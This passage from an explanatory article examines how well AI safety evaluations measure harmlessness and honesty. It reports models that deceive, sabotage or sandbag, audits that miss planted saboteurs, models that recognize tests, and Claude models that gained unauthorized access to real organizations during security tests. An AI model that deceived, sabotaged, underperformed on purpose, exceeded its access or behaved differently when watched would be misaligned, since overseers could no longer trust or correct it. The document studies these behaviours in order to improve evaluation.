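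A prompt may also change what a model believes. Smith's team told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a different model, and Gemini then claimed to be Qwen. Telling Gemini "You can stop roleplaying now" almost always made it drop its MASK roles, but it dropped the Qwen role only when the original prompt had said "Pretend you are Qwen". The researchers infer that the plain prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about itself, which would make its claim sincere. They think it less likely that Gemini was merely obeying the system prompt, but their comparison doesn't rule this out, because an obedient model that was never told to pretend would have no pretence to stop.

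MASK's labels can also miss deception. In another item, a visitor asks whether a church's staff know of any rodents. The model admitted that they did, but invented reassuring details, such as a claim that the rodents stayed well away from the sanctuary. MASK checks only one proposition, in this case whether the staff knew of rodents, so it did not label the reply a lie. A second model judge that read the whole conversation labeled it deceptive, and the two methods disagreed on many items. Smith and colleagues consider this less of a problem when an evaluator only compares models, since large differences should still be detectable.

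They examine five ways round these difficulties and find all of them useful but none sufficient:

| Workaround | Attraction | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Look for known falsehoods instead of deception | No need to establish an intention; examples are easier to produce | The evaluator must still identify the belief and decide whether role-play counts |
| Read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers | An explicit plan to mislead makes the label clear | Deception without a written plan gets the label "honest", and future models may write no plan |
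| Train a known belief into a model | The evaluator seems to know the belief in advance | Checking that the training worked raises the same questions about belief |
| Study deception in realistic work | Actions can contradict words | There are more rival explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically there |
| Train a detector on simple cases and hope that it generalizes | This has worked elsewhere in machine learning | Testing the hope requires the missing examples |

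One of their proposals needs no labels for individual statements. Two equally good players play a game in which lying sometimes pays off, so each should win half the time. The researchers then give one player the detector. If that player wins clearly more than half the time, the detector probably provides useful information. The researchers must also check that the detector isn't just recognizing which role in the game rewards lying.

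### Newer collections of labelled lies

Liars' Bench, a dataset that Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, uses the first workaround, labelling statements that contradict a model's belief. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes it as covering six scenarios. An early version of one scenario shows how hard the labels are to defend. The user asks a multiple-choice biology question, says the right answer will help build a bioweapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the plan. Smith's team doubts that this was deception, because a model trying to fool the user would be unlikely to say so. The dataset's creators have since made the prompts less heavy-handed.

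A detector's high score doesn't show that the labels it was tested against are right. Jev separated the replies that MASK labels as lies from the other replies with an AUROC between 0.95 and 0.99 on three types of item. But Jev's input included the model's five answers to the belief questions, and MASK produces its labels by comparing the same kind of answers with the reply. The result therefore shows that Jev can reproduce MASK's procedure, including any mistake in MASK's account of belief.

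Research on human lies gives another reason for caution. Velutharambath and colleagues labelled written arguments by whether they matched their writers' stated beliefs. Several kinds of automatic detector that had done well on older datasets performed close to chance on these arguments. The researchers conclude that the earlier successes probably relied on quirks of data collection. A detector for AI systems could similarly learn to recognize the theatrical style of a secret agent scene but miss a plain false statement about a padlock.

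### Reading intentions into prompted behaviour

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), written at the UK AI Security Institute, objects more broadly to how researchers describe such behaviour in work on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. It compares this work with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, her trainers took this as evidence of real language. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was a repeated request for an orange.

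Summerfield and colleagues see a similar risk when researchers write a dramatic scenario, give a model conflicting goals and describe its behaviour as a wish to deceive or survive. A model told to recommend one dessert, but given information that another is better, may waver between the two. They argue that some reports of models resisting shutdown have the same structure in a more frightening scenario. In a study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers instructed a model to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and it did, which a model that simply follows instructions would also do. They add that an actor's convincing performance as a gangster tells us nothing about the actor's own beliefs or behaviour offstage.

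They accept that it may be reasonable to ascribe intentions to a system because it behaves as if it had them, but think that many studies haven't justified doing so. Smith and colleagues defend such ascriptions using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief lets us predict its behaviour. For example, a programmer may say that Gemini "thinks" a project uses one software tool when the project uses another. This is useful if it helps the programmer correct the prompt and get the right code, whatever Gemini's inner life is like.

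They also explain why it is harder to infer a model's beliefs than an animal's. An observer who knows what an animal wants, such as food or safety, can infer what it believes from what it does. Nobody knows with the same confidence what a language model wants, if anything. In ordinary conversation, a model's only actions are statements, so an evaluator has no other behavior to compare them with.

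Some evaluators avoid part of the dispute by using different terms. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* describes what MASK calls lies as "inconsistent with knowledge". This label no longer implies an intention to deceive, but it still attributes knowledge to the model, and the change of name doesn't affect the scores.

Both groups want more controlled comparisons, and an evaluator could make one with the mammoth item. In one version, the visitor knows nothing about mammoths. In a second, the visitor is a palaeontologist who says that they are extinct. If the model claims to have a live mammoth in 60% of runs with the first visitor and 10% with the second, it may be responding to what it can make the visitor believe. But the palaeontologist's remark also reminds the model that mammoths are extinct, so a third version should keep the first visitor and put the same reminder in the system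 prompt, which the visitor cannot see. If the rate there is still close to 60%, the reminder doesn't explain the drop. A rate of 60% in all three versions would suggest that the model is following a sales script regardless of what the visitor believes.

In either case, the model tells the first visitor something false in 60% of runs. A zoo that wants to protect its visitors can act on that figure without deciding whether the model intends to deceive them. Which explanation is right matters more to someone who wants to predict how the model would behave as a financial adviser.

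## Trying the evaluation on models built to have the property

The company can build a model whose harmlessness it knows in advance, which it has never had before. Researchers call a model deliberately given a known flaw a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists breed for experiments. If the company builds a model that readily helps burglars and its test still gives that model a high harmlessness score, something is wrong with the test.

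### Groups that should differ

Health researchers check their rating scales in a similar way. *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales* lists "differentiation by known groups" as one of four indicators of construct validity. In *Tool for Nursing Acuity Measurement*, a study of a Swedish scale for how much nursing hospital patients need, researchers predicted that patients on a combined medicine and stroke ward would need more basic care than patients on a cardiac ward, who tend to be younger and better able to walk. They also predicted no difference between two stroke wards with similar patients. The second prediction matters because a scale that found differences between any two wards could pass the first.

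The company could ask a separate team for twenty versions of its model. Ten get extra training that makes them help with the listed crimes, and ten get the same amount of extra training on harmless material. The team numbers the versions in random order. The testers, who don't know which is which, run the 400 prompts on each version and flag every one that scores below 85%. Suppose they flag eight of the ten versions trained to help with crimes and clear nine of the ten others. Counted over whole models instead of replies, the test's sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 90%.

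Both rates depend on the cutoff. If flagging everything below 90% catches all ten altered versions but also four of the others, sensitivity rises to 100% and specificity falls to 60%. The company should therefore set the cutoff before anyone reveals which versions are which.

The unaltered versions need extra training too, because any extra training can damage a model. If only the altered versions wrote garbled replies, a test that detected garbling would look like an excellent test of harmlessness.

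### Ten quirks and an automated evaluation

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) tried an automated evaluation on models built to have the property being measured. The evaluation tool, also called Bloom, is an open-source tool from Anthropic. A researcher describes a behaviour in words, and language models then invent scenarios, play the user in conversations with the model under test, and score each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

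The researchers used system prompts instead of training to give Claude models ten quirks, such as flattering the user or becoming increasingly peppy as a conversation goes on. They hid these prompts from the judge. For each quirk, Bloom ran 50 conversations with the altered model and 50 with the unmodified one, and the researchers repeated the comparison three times. Bloom clearly separated the two models for nine of the ten quirks.

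The exception was self-promotion. When Gupta and colleagues read the transcripts, they found that plain Claude promoted itself about as often as the altered version. Bloom had probably measured both correctly, and the mistake was assuming that they differed. An evaluator should check this assumption before the trial, because it is easy to excuse a test after it has failed.

Telling two models apart is also easier than classifying one on its own. According to Bloom's summary of the conversations about emotional bonding, 40% of those with unaltered Claude showed concerning levels of emotional engagement, so a company that flagged any model above 30% would have flagged it. The nine successes show that Bloom's scores respond to the planted quirks, but they don't provide a cutoff for a new model that has no unaltered version to compare it with.

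To compare Bloom's judge with people, the researchers also labelled 40 transcripts by hand and had 11 models score them. Claude Opus 4.1 matched the human ranking best, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. Opus and the human labels agreed most often on very low and very high scores, which suits a measure based on a cutoff. However, the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, so a different judge might need its own adjustments.

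The results also depend on which model plays the user. When GPT-5 played the user, the peppy model scored only about 1 point higher than the plain one, compared with about 6 points when the other models did. A company that validates Bloom with one set of models can't assume it works with another.

In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI agent wrote the whole evaluation. The resulting tests distinguished models with a planted behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. The failures were concentrated in a few subtle or rare behaviours, so the 88% figure overstates how well the method works for those.

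### Blind trials with innocent models

Bloom measures a behaviour that someone has named. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a more exploratory tool, in which an auditor model improvises scenarios from short written instructions and a judge scores the transcripts on 36 dimensions. One of these is "misaligned behavior", which Anthropic calls "inherently subjective". Anthropic advises users to compare models' scores instead of treating them as absolute, and to calibrate the judge against transcripts they have reviewed themselves. The tool's reliability matters because Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

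Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's audit on five models. Training had made three of them sabotage Anthropic's own work, for example by deleting data, and the other two were benign. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 instructions. Samuel Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to review the results without knowing which models were which. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models.

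Without Bowman, the automated agent would have caught one of the three saboteurs. The judge had usually flagged individual acts of sabotage correctly, but the evidence was lost when the agent summarized thousands of transcripts. Suppose a saboteur commits clear sabotage in 21 of 2,100 transcripts, each scoring 10, and its other transcripts average 3 because it is generally erratic. Its overall average is 3.07, while a benign model that is just as erratic averages 3.00. Bowman succeeded by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. The company's 92% is also an average, so its testers should read the worst failures as well as count them.

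The benign models made this trial harder than a normal audit because they misbehaved more than Anthropic's commercial Claude models. Treutlein and colleagues note that the scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs if the benign models had behaved as well as the commercial ones. The trial was easy in another respect, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

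A trial led by the UK AI Security Institute, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), went much worse. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests of ability. The other three were benign but had oddities, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the underperformers. It caught one, missed the other and wrongly accused all three benign models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it found the one it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly.

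If the trial had included only the two underperformers, the first result would have been one out of two, which looks respectable. Including the benign models showed that the team was treating anything odd as a sign of underperformance.

### Finding a flaw that nobody has named

In some trials, an auditor must discover what the flaw is. In a 2025 game run by Anthropic, three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective. When Anthropic gave the same game to an AI investigator, it succeeded 13% of the time, or 42% when many copies pooled their findings. The researchers had also used this game to develop the investigator, so the rates may be lower on an unfamiliar model. Anthropic reports that a separate red-teaming agent, which held hundreds of conversations in parallel, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review its many transcripts.

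In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger collection of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. An AI investigator examines a model and submits ten guesses, and it succeeds if any of them matches the planted behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which uses a helper model to write many varied prompts.

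The investigator missed some behaviors much more often than others. It reliably found flattery and other habits that appear in ordinary replies. It found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users who are wrong in only 17 of 64. It rarely detected that a model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Giving the investigator Petri's transcripts raised the deference count to 41 but lowered the animal welfare count to 37, and overall success fell to 30.9%.

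These success rates have no matching false-alarm rate, because the investigator can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. It would also be hard to decide what counts as a false alarm. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks that the original model already had, so a guess scored as wrong may describe a real flaw that nobody planted.

### What ten out of ten proves

Suppose the company improves its test, repeats the trial and catches all ten altered versions. If the test misses a share m of all such models, the chance of catching ten out of ten is (1 − m)¹⁰. The largest m that still gives this result at least 5% of the time is:

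m = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Even with a perfect result, the evaluation could therefore still miss up to about 26% of flawed models, at 95% confidence. The company would need to catch 59 out of 59 to bring that limit below 5%. The same calculation, extended to allow for misses, gives the limits below.

| Trial | Altered models detected | Miss rate could be as high as | Benign models wrongly flagged | False-alarm rate could be as high as |
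|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom, ten quirks | 9 of 10 | 39% | Not measured | – |
| Anthropic's red-teaming agent | 7 of 10 | 61% | Not reported | – |
| Saboteurs, agent with human auditor | 3 of 3 | 63% | 0 of 2 | 78% |
| Underperformers, first phase | 1 of 2 | 97% | 3 of 3 | 100% |

Taylor and colleagues likewise write that their ten models (including five from a practice round) and one team of auditors are too few to estimate detection rates.

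Even these limits are optimistic, because they treat the models as a random sample of flawed models, when researchers chose which flaws to plant. Repeating a test on the same models doesn't help much. Sheshadri's team ran each set of tools 896 times, 16 times on each of 56 models, but those runs cover only 14 behaviours.

### An answer to be wrong about

Testing an evaluation on models built to have the property gives the evaluator a known answer to check the results against, which is otherwise hard to get when the criterion is assigned. If a company's judge and a rival's judge disagree about whether a reply is "usable", each may be following its own rule correctly. But a team that altered ten versions of a model knows which ten it altered, however "usable" is defined, so it can check whether the evaluation identifies them.

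Altering a model is not enough for the team to know that the change made it harmful. Suppose the team trained the ten versions to explain how to make injections safer, and the test flagged all ten. The company would report a sensitivity of 100%, but the needle clinic would count all ten flags as false alarms.

The trials differ in how much they depend on this kind of judgement. Taylor and colleagues required each underperformer to answer at least 10 percentage points more questions correctly when they switched off its handicap, which anyone can check against the answer key. Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model rate their models' replies to confirm that the models had the planted behaviours. If an evaluator uses similar judges to confirm a flaw and to test for it, the judges may make the same mistake about what counts as flattery.

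The definition also limits which flaws researchers plant. Gupta and colleagues used the same description to give a model its quirk and to tell Bloom what to look for. This is a fair test of whether Bloom can detect what a researcher describes, but it cannot show that the description was a good one. Because the company's list omits stalking, its team would not build a model that helps stalkers, and the test could still catch ten out of ten planted flaws. The company could reduce this problem by asking the stalking charity to specify some of the planted flaws without telling the people who write the test what they are.

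Testing on planted flaws still leaves out flaws that nobody has thought of. To look for these, Anthropic uses Petri to explore for unexpected behaviour and Bloom to measure how common it is. There is some evidence that exploration works. The red-teaming agent found that Claude Opus 4 tends to drift into expressions of spiritual bliss in long conversations with a copy of itself, which was not one of the planted test behaviours. But this discovery doesn't show how many other flaws the agent missed. Exploration also depends on its starting instructions. Sheshadri and colleagues partly attribute Petri's weak results to default instructions that mostly concern sabotage, while most of their planted behaviours were of other kinds.

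### Planted flaws and natural ones

A planted flaw may be cruder than one that arises accidentally in ordinary training. Anthropic concedes that its artificial behaviours may be unrepresentative, but values them because they provide a known answer. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that narrow training makes their models easier to audit than models whose flaws emerge more diffusely. In their results, average auditing success on the same 14 behaviours ranged from 22.2% to 51.3%, depending on how they had trained the models.

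Crude training can also make a flaw harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined two published collections of model organisms. In one, 80 models with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car scored about 14% lower than the original model on conversation quality, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original's. In the other, they tested a tool for inferring a model's behaviour from its internal activity. Across 19 models, the tool worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Auditors who test their tools on damaged models may therefore underrate some of those tools.

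Wang, Bau and Wallace propose that, before using a model organism, researchers check that it shows the planted behaviour when it should and not otherwise, keeps its general abilities, and still produces natural-looking output. All 11 projects they reviewed had measured the planted behaviour, but none had fully reported the effect on general conversation. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models trained in several ways, because nobody knows which way best imitates the flaws of future systems.

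Treutlein and colleagues defend their trial as a test of basic cases. If the audit had missed models that openly deleted data, Anthropic would have had little reason to trust it to detect anything subtler. They conclude that the audit would probably detect current Claude models openly sabotaging the company. They leave it to later trials to test whether it would catch sabotage that looks like an honest mistake.

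## Whether the score predicts behaviour in use

A customer who buys the company's model wants to know how it will behave after release. That question involves both predictive validity (agreement with later outcomes) and external validity (whether the result holds outside the test), and a score can have one without the other. Suppose the company's model gives usable help with crimes in 8% of single messages but in 20% of long conversations. The 8% does not hold outside the test, but if every rival model gets worse in long conversations by a similar factor, the test still predicts which model will do best in them.

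Assigned criteria make predictions harder to check. A bank that scores loan applicants can later see who repaid. The company will have only a log of conversations, and someone must decide which of them contain harm. If the company applies its own definition, a successful forecast shows that the model breaks the company's rule about as often as expected. The needle clinic, which rejects that rule, still has no forecast of what it considers harm.

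### Forecasting the behaviour of GPT-5.4

OpenAI has published forecasts of this kind along with the outcomes. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, start from real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model:

1. Draw a random sample of users' messages, each with the conversation that led up to it.
2. Remove everything that came afterwards, and have the new model write the next reply.
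3. Run an automated audit of these replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each listed kind, and count how often it occurs.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

They tracked 20 categories for GPT-5.4. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as hate or help with crimes, and nine concern misaligned behaviour, such as inventing the result of a search. They compared the forecasts with about 700,000 real conversations from March 2026. They had registered three hypotheses in advance:

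- The forecasts would be more accurate than simply assuming that the rates for the previous model, GPT-5.2, would continue.
- They would be more accurate than estimates based on Challenging Prompts, an OpenAI safety test made of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave.
- No new kind of misbehaviour would occur in 0.003% or more of conversations.

The results did not support the first hypothesis. The simulation beat the old rates in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average (p = 0.66). It beat Challenging Prompts in six of the nine categories that the test covers (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat that result as confirmatory, because they corrected errors in the comparison after seeing the outcomes. They had also improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release, though before they looked at the outcomes. The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour, which is what the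 third hypothesis predicted.

Forecasts generally fell within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The table gives five examples, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2's actual rate | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent crime | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
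| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues' forecast was 21 times too low for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. They trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that if the two had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

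The simulation was most useful where behaviour changed. It predicted the new rate more accurately than the old rate did in eight of the 11 categories whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. For a minor update, a developer might predict behaviour just as well by assuming that nothing will change.

The comparison with Challenging Prompts is more relevant to the company's 92%, because that score also comes from an ordinary safety test built from selected prompts. In 13 cases over three releases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Challenging Prompts predicted the direction of the change in seven of them, about as well as chance, and the simulation predicted it in 12. For help with non-violent crime, the share of unsafe replies on the test fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.2 to 0.0% for GPT-5.4, while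 the rate in real use fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000.

Thirteen cases is a small number, and OpenAI was assessing its own method on its own models. The sample also left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and software that uses the models through the API. A test made of difficult cases, such as Challenging Prompts, can still show how a model fails under pressure, even if it poorly predicts how often those failures occur in use.

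### The same graders on both sides

In every comparison, GPT-5 Thinking graded both the simulated and real replies. Suppose the company runs the same kind of study with its faulty judge, which misses 56% of harmful replies because they open politely. If 100 in every 100,000 replies are harmful both in the simulation and in use, the judge will flag 44 in each. The forecast will look perfect, even though both figures are less than half the true rate.

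A gap in the definition has the same effect. If the list of crimes omits stalking, neither count includes it. The OpenAI study is therefore good evidence that its graders' results in simulation roughly predict their results in use. Calculator hacking shows that this was not guaranteed. But the match between forecast and outcome is not evidence that the 20 categories capture what people mean by harm.

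The company could learn more by grading both sets of replies again under the clinic's rule. Suppose the simulation predicted 40 cases under the company's rule and 44 occurred, but it predicted only 15 under the clinic's rule and 60 occurred, because the model tends to withhold safety advice late in long conversations, which the simulation rarely reached. The clinic then couldn't rely on the simulation, even though the company could.

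Outsiders can attempt similar forecasts without the developer's logs. Williams and colleagues repeated theirs with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. The stalking charity could run such conversations through a model and grade the replies by its own definition, but it would still need someone with access to data from real use to check the forecast.

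### Outcomes that the company does not grade

Complaints are one possible external check on the score, useful for over-refusal but poor for harmlessness. A locksmith who cannot get an answer has a reason to complain, but a burglar who gets good advice will not complain, and the victim seldom knows that a model was involved.

Expert review is better but expensive when failures are rare. At 12 harmful replies per 100,000, specialists would have to read about 8,000 replies, on average, to find one. A judge can sort the replies first. Suppose it flags 200 of a million real replies, and specialists confirm that 90 of these are harmful. They also read a random sample of 10,000 unflagged replies and find one harmful reply that the judge missed. This suggests about 100 harmful replies among all those unflagged, so the best estimate of the total is 190, but the true number could be anywhere from about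 90 to 650. The specialists also need a definition of "harmful", which someone other than the evaluator should choose if the check is meant to be independent.

Incident reports start from real events. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. Just over a week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its models had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Fortune, 2026). A model's login to a server can be observed, but whether the model had permission depends on the server's owner, so the developer doesn't control that part of the label.

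However, victims' reports miss many events. According to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026), Anthropic found the breaches only after OpenAI's disclosure, and two of the three organizations had not noticed them. A count of victims' reports would therefore have included at most one of the three breaches.

People can also agree on what the logs show but disagree about what went wrong. The models were taking part in capture-the-flag exercises, in which the task is to break into a mock system. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* says that all three models wrongly assumed they were still in a simulation. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, adds that each behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real.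 Readers may therefore disagree about whether to blame the people who set up the tests or any model that carried on despite the evidence. The explanation in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, describes a malfunction of the models due to misconfigured tests. An AI system generated that explanation, so even this outside record partly reflects how a machine applied somebody's definition.

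### The breaches and the earlier system cards

The three models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal prototype. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7, published on 16 April 2026, has chapters on cyber evaluations, malicious use of agents, a behavioural audit and evaluation awareness. These subjects are close to what happened, but the chapter headings do not show that Anthropic measured whether a model stops when a target turns out to be real, which is different from measuring how well it breaks into mock systems.

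The company's overall verdict is also hard to treat as a forecast. 4o4-ai, a website that summarizes commentary on the Opus 4.7 card, quotes a rating of "very low" alignment risk. According to the card for a later model, Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gave the same rating to Claude Fable 5, but that rating is not a forecast for Mythos 5. "Very low" doesn't translate into an expected number of breaches, so three incidents neither confirm nor refute it. The earliest incident dates from April, the month in which the Opus 4.7 card appeared, so it may have happened before the card was published. All three incidents happened during tests, so they show what these models did when they could reach real systems, but not how often customers would see anything similar.

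The breaches could have tested a forecast that named a behaviour and how often it would occur. For example, a developer could predict that a model will continue an attack in fewer than 1 in 100 runs after it reads that the target belongs to a real company. The developer could stage that situation safely with a fictional company, then compare the result with any real cases that came to light.

### Failures too rare to see in a test

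The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and found that six were affected. That is about 4 in 100,000. If affected runs occur independently at this rate, a test of 1,000 runs has a 4% chance of including at least one.

Suppose the company's next model passes all of 1,000 prompts. The formula for catching ten altered models out of ten also applies here. With n independent prompts and no failures, the highest possible failure rate, at 95% confidence, is:

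p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With no failures in 1,000 prompts, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3%, about 100 times the 0.003% threshold in the OpenAI study. If users made a million such requests a day, a 0.3% failure rate would mean 3,000 failures a day. To lower the limit to 0.003%, the company would need about 100,000 prompts without a failure.

Williams and colleagues used even more conversations because they were looking for unknown kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that their audit would catch any new kind that appeared at least ten times. In 700,000 conversations, a kind with a rate of 0.00286% should appear about 20 times and has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They allowed for up to ten new kinds, so the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%. The assumption about the audit is the weak point, because the main evidence for it is that the audit would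 have caught calculator hacking before an earlier release, and that behaviour was fairly common.

The 0.3% limit also depends on the judge catching every harmful reply. The company's judge flags only 44% of them, so finding no flagged replies on 1,000 prompts would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.7%. If the staff wrote the prompts, the calculation gives no limit on the failure rate in real use, because the prompts are not a sample of real use.

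Random sampling is inefficient when most conversations are about recipes and homework. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose 1% of real conversations mention weapons, drugs or break-ins, and failures happen only in those. If the company draws 10,000 conversations from that 1% and finds no failures, the failure rate is at most 0.03% within the group and at most 0.0003% across all use. That upper limit is a tenth of the study's threshold and requires only a seventieth as many conversations. However, the method can miss failures that occur where nobody expected them, such as in a conversation about gardening that turns to poisons.

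A simulation of one million conversations will probably miss very rare failures. A catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in it.

### Describing an action and taking it

When a chat model explains how to force a lock, its reply is itself the harmful help, so the company's test at least observes the behaviour it is supposed to measure. An AI agent can also take actions, because it combines a language model with a scaffold, the software that supplies the model with information and carries out its commands. Many safety tests only describe a situation to the model without its scaffold and ask what it would do or which action is right.

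Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that such tests assume the answers carry over to the same model inside a scaffold and to the range of situations in which the model will be used. They focus on the scaffold, which they think researchers have neglected.

In one example, a questionnaire describes a situation in which the model works inside an AI company, a safer version will replace it tomorrow, and it could secretly copy itself. The model is then asked whether it would do so. An agent actually in that position would see colleagues' messages about lunch, a fire safety policy, a cheerful email about an upgrade, and a folder of deployment files, none of which would mention copying. The agent would have to realize that the email was about its own replacement, think of copying itself, and work out how.

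The agent also builds its own sequence of actions instead of choosing from a list. It gets feedback and can change its approach over many steps. Its scaffold may give it a memory and prompt it to plan, which changes how it reasons.

Some of the evidence that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite directly shows that models can behave well in chat but not as agents. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models which usually refuse harmful requests in conversation often carry them out as agents. After MacDiarmid and colleagues applied standard safety training to a misaligned model, it behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Other evidence is weaker. In one comparison, a model with access to tools answered 27.3% of a set of questions correctly, while a similar model without tools answered 3.9% correctly. This shows that tools make a model more capable, but not that they make it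 less careful. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and the question open.

An evaluator could test whether a questionnaire predicts behaviour by asking a model what it would do in 100 situations and then staging each one with working tools. Suppose the model answers that it would decline the harmful action in 98 situations, but declines in only 80 when it can act. The questionnaire underestimates the failure rate, giving 2% instead of 20%. If the evaluator repeats this with 30 models and those with the best answers also behave best, the evaluator could still use the questionnaire to compare models.

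### The evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in pre-release tests and in the real world. It gives three reasons: many benchmarks don't measure what their designers claim, good results don't reliably predict behaviour in use, and no one can anticipate every way a model will fail.

In one study, researchers gave language models extra training to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores hardly changed. A customer who adjusts the tone of a company's model could therefore make it less safe than the company measured, without the usual benchmarks showing the change.

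Bengio and colleagues also report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. This is evaluation awareness, and it threatens external validity if a model behaves better when it thinks someone is testing it. Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways for GPT-5.2:

| Measure | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| A detector classifies the conversation as a test | 5.38% | 98.9% to 100% |
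| The model's written reasoning states that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The model reasons about how someone will oversee or grade it | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

The simulated conversations came within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones on all three measures, which strongly supports starting from real conversations.

The near-perfect detection rate shows that the tests are recognizable, but it does not show that the model under test recognized them. The detector was a separate GPT-5.2 that had the whole conversation and explicit instructions to classify it, and it relied mostly on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. The tested model's written reasoning is more direct evidence, but the model may recognize a test without writing that down.

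A model may also recognize a test and still answer as it would in use. To check, the company could put the same burglary question into an exam format and into a real conversation about a lost key. If the model gives usable help in 2% of the exam versions and 7% of the conversations, its test score probably makes it look safer than it is. The company would need to check that the model didn't help more often because the lost key was a better excuse, for instance by adding the same story to the exam version.

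The breaches that Anthropic disclosed suggest the opposite danger, since the models attacked real systems that they mistook for simulated ones. A model that has learned to treat strange situations as tests may be more careful in them because it expects to be graded, or less careful because it thinks nothing is at stake. An evaluator should therefore measure whether the model becomes more or less careful before adjusting a score for this effect.

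### When realism is dangerous

External validity is weakest for the behaviours that worry researchers most. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control: agency, autonomous replication, goal misgeneralization (pursuing a goal that only matched the intended one in training), persuasion, reward hacking, self-preservation, situational awareness and strategic deception. Some studies covered more than one property, which made 25 pairs of study and property. Three raters marked each pair as reasonable, needing caution or insufficient on three kinds of validity from the classification by Salaudeen and colleagues: construct, content and external.

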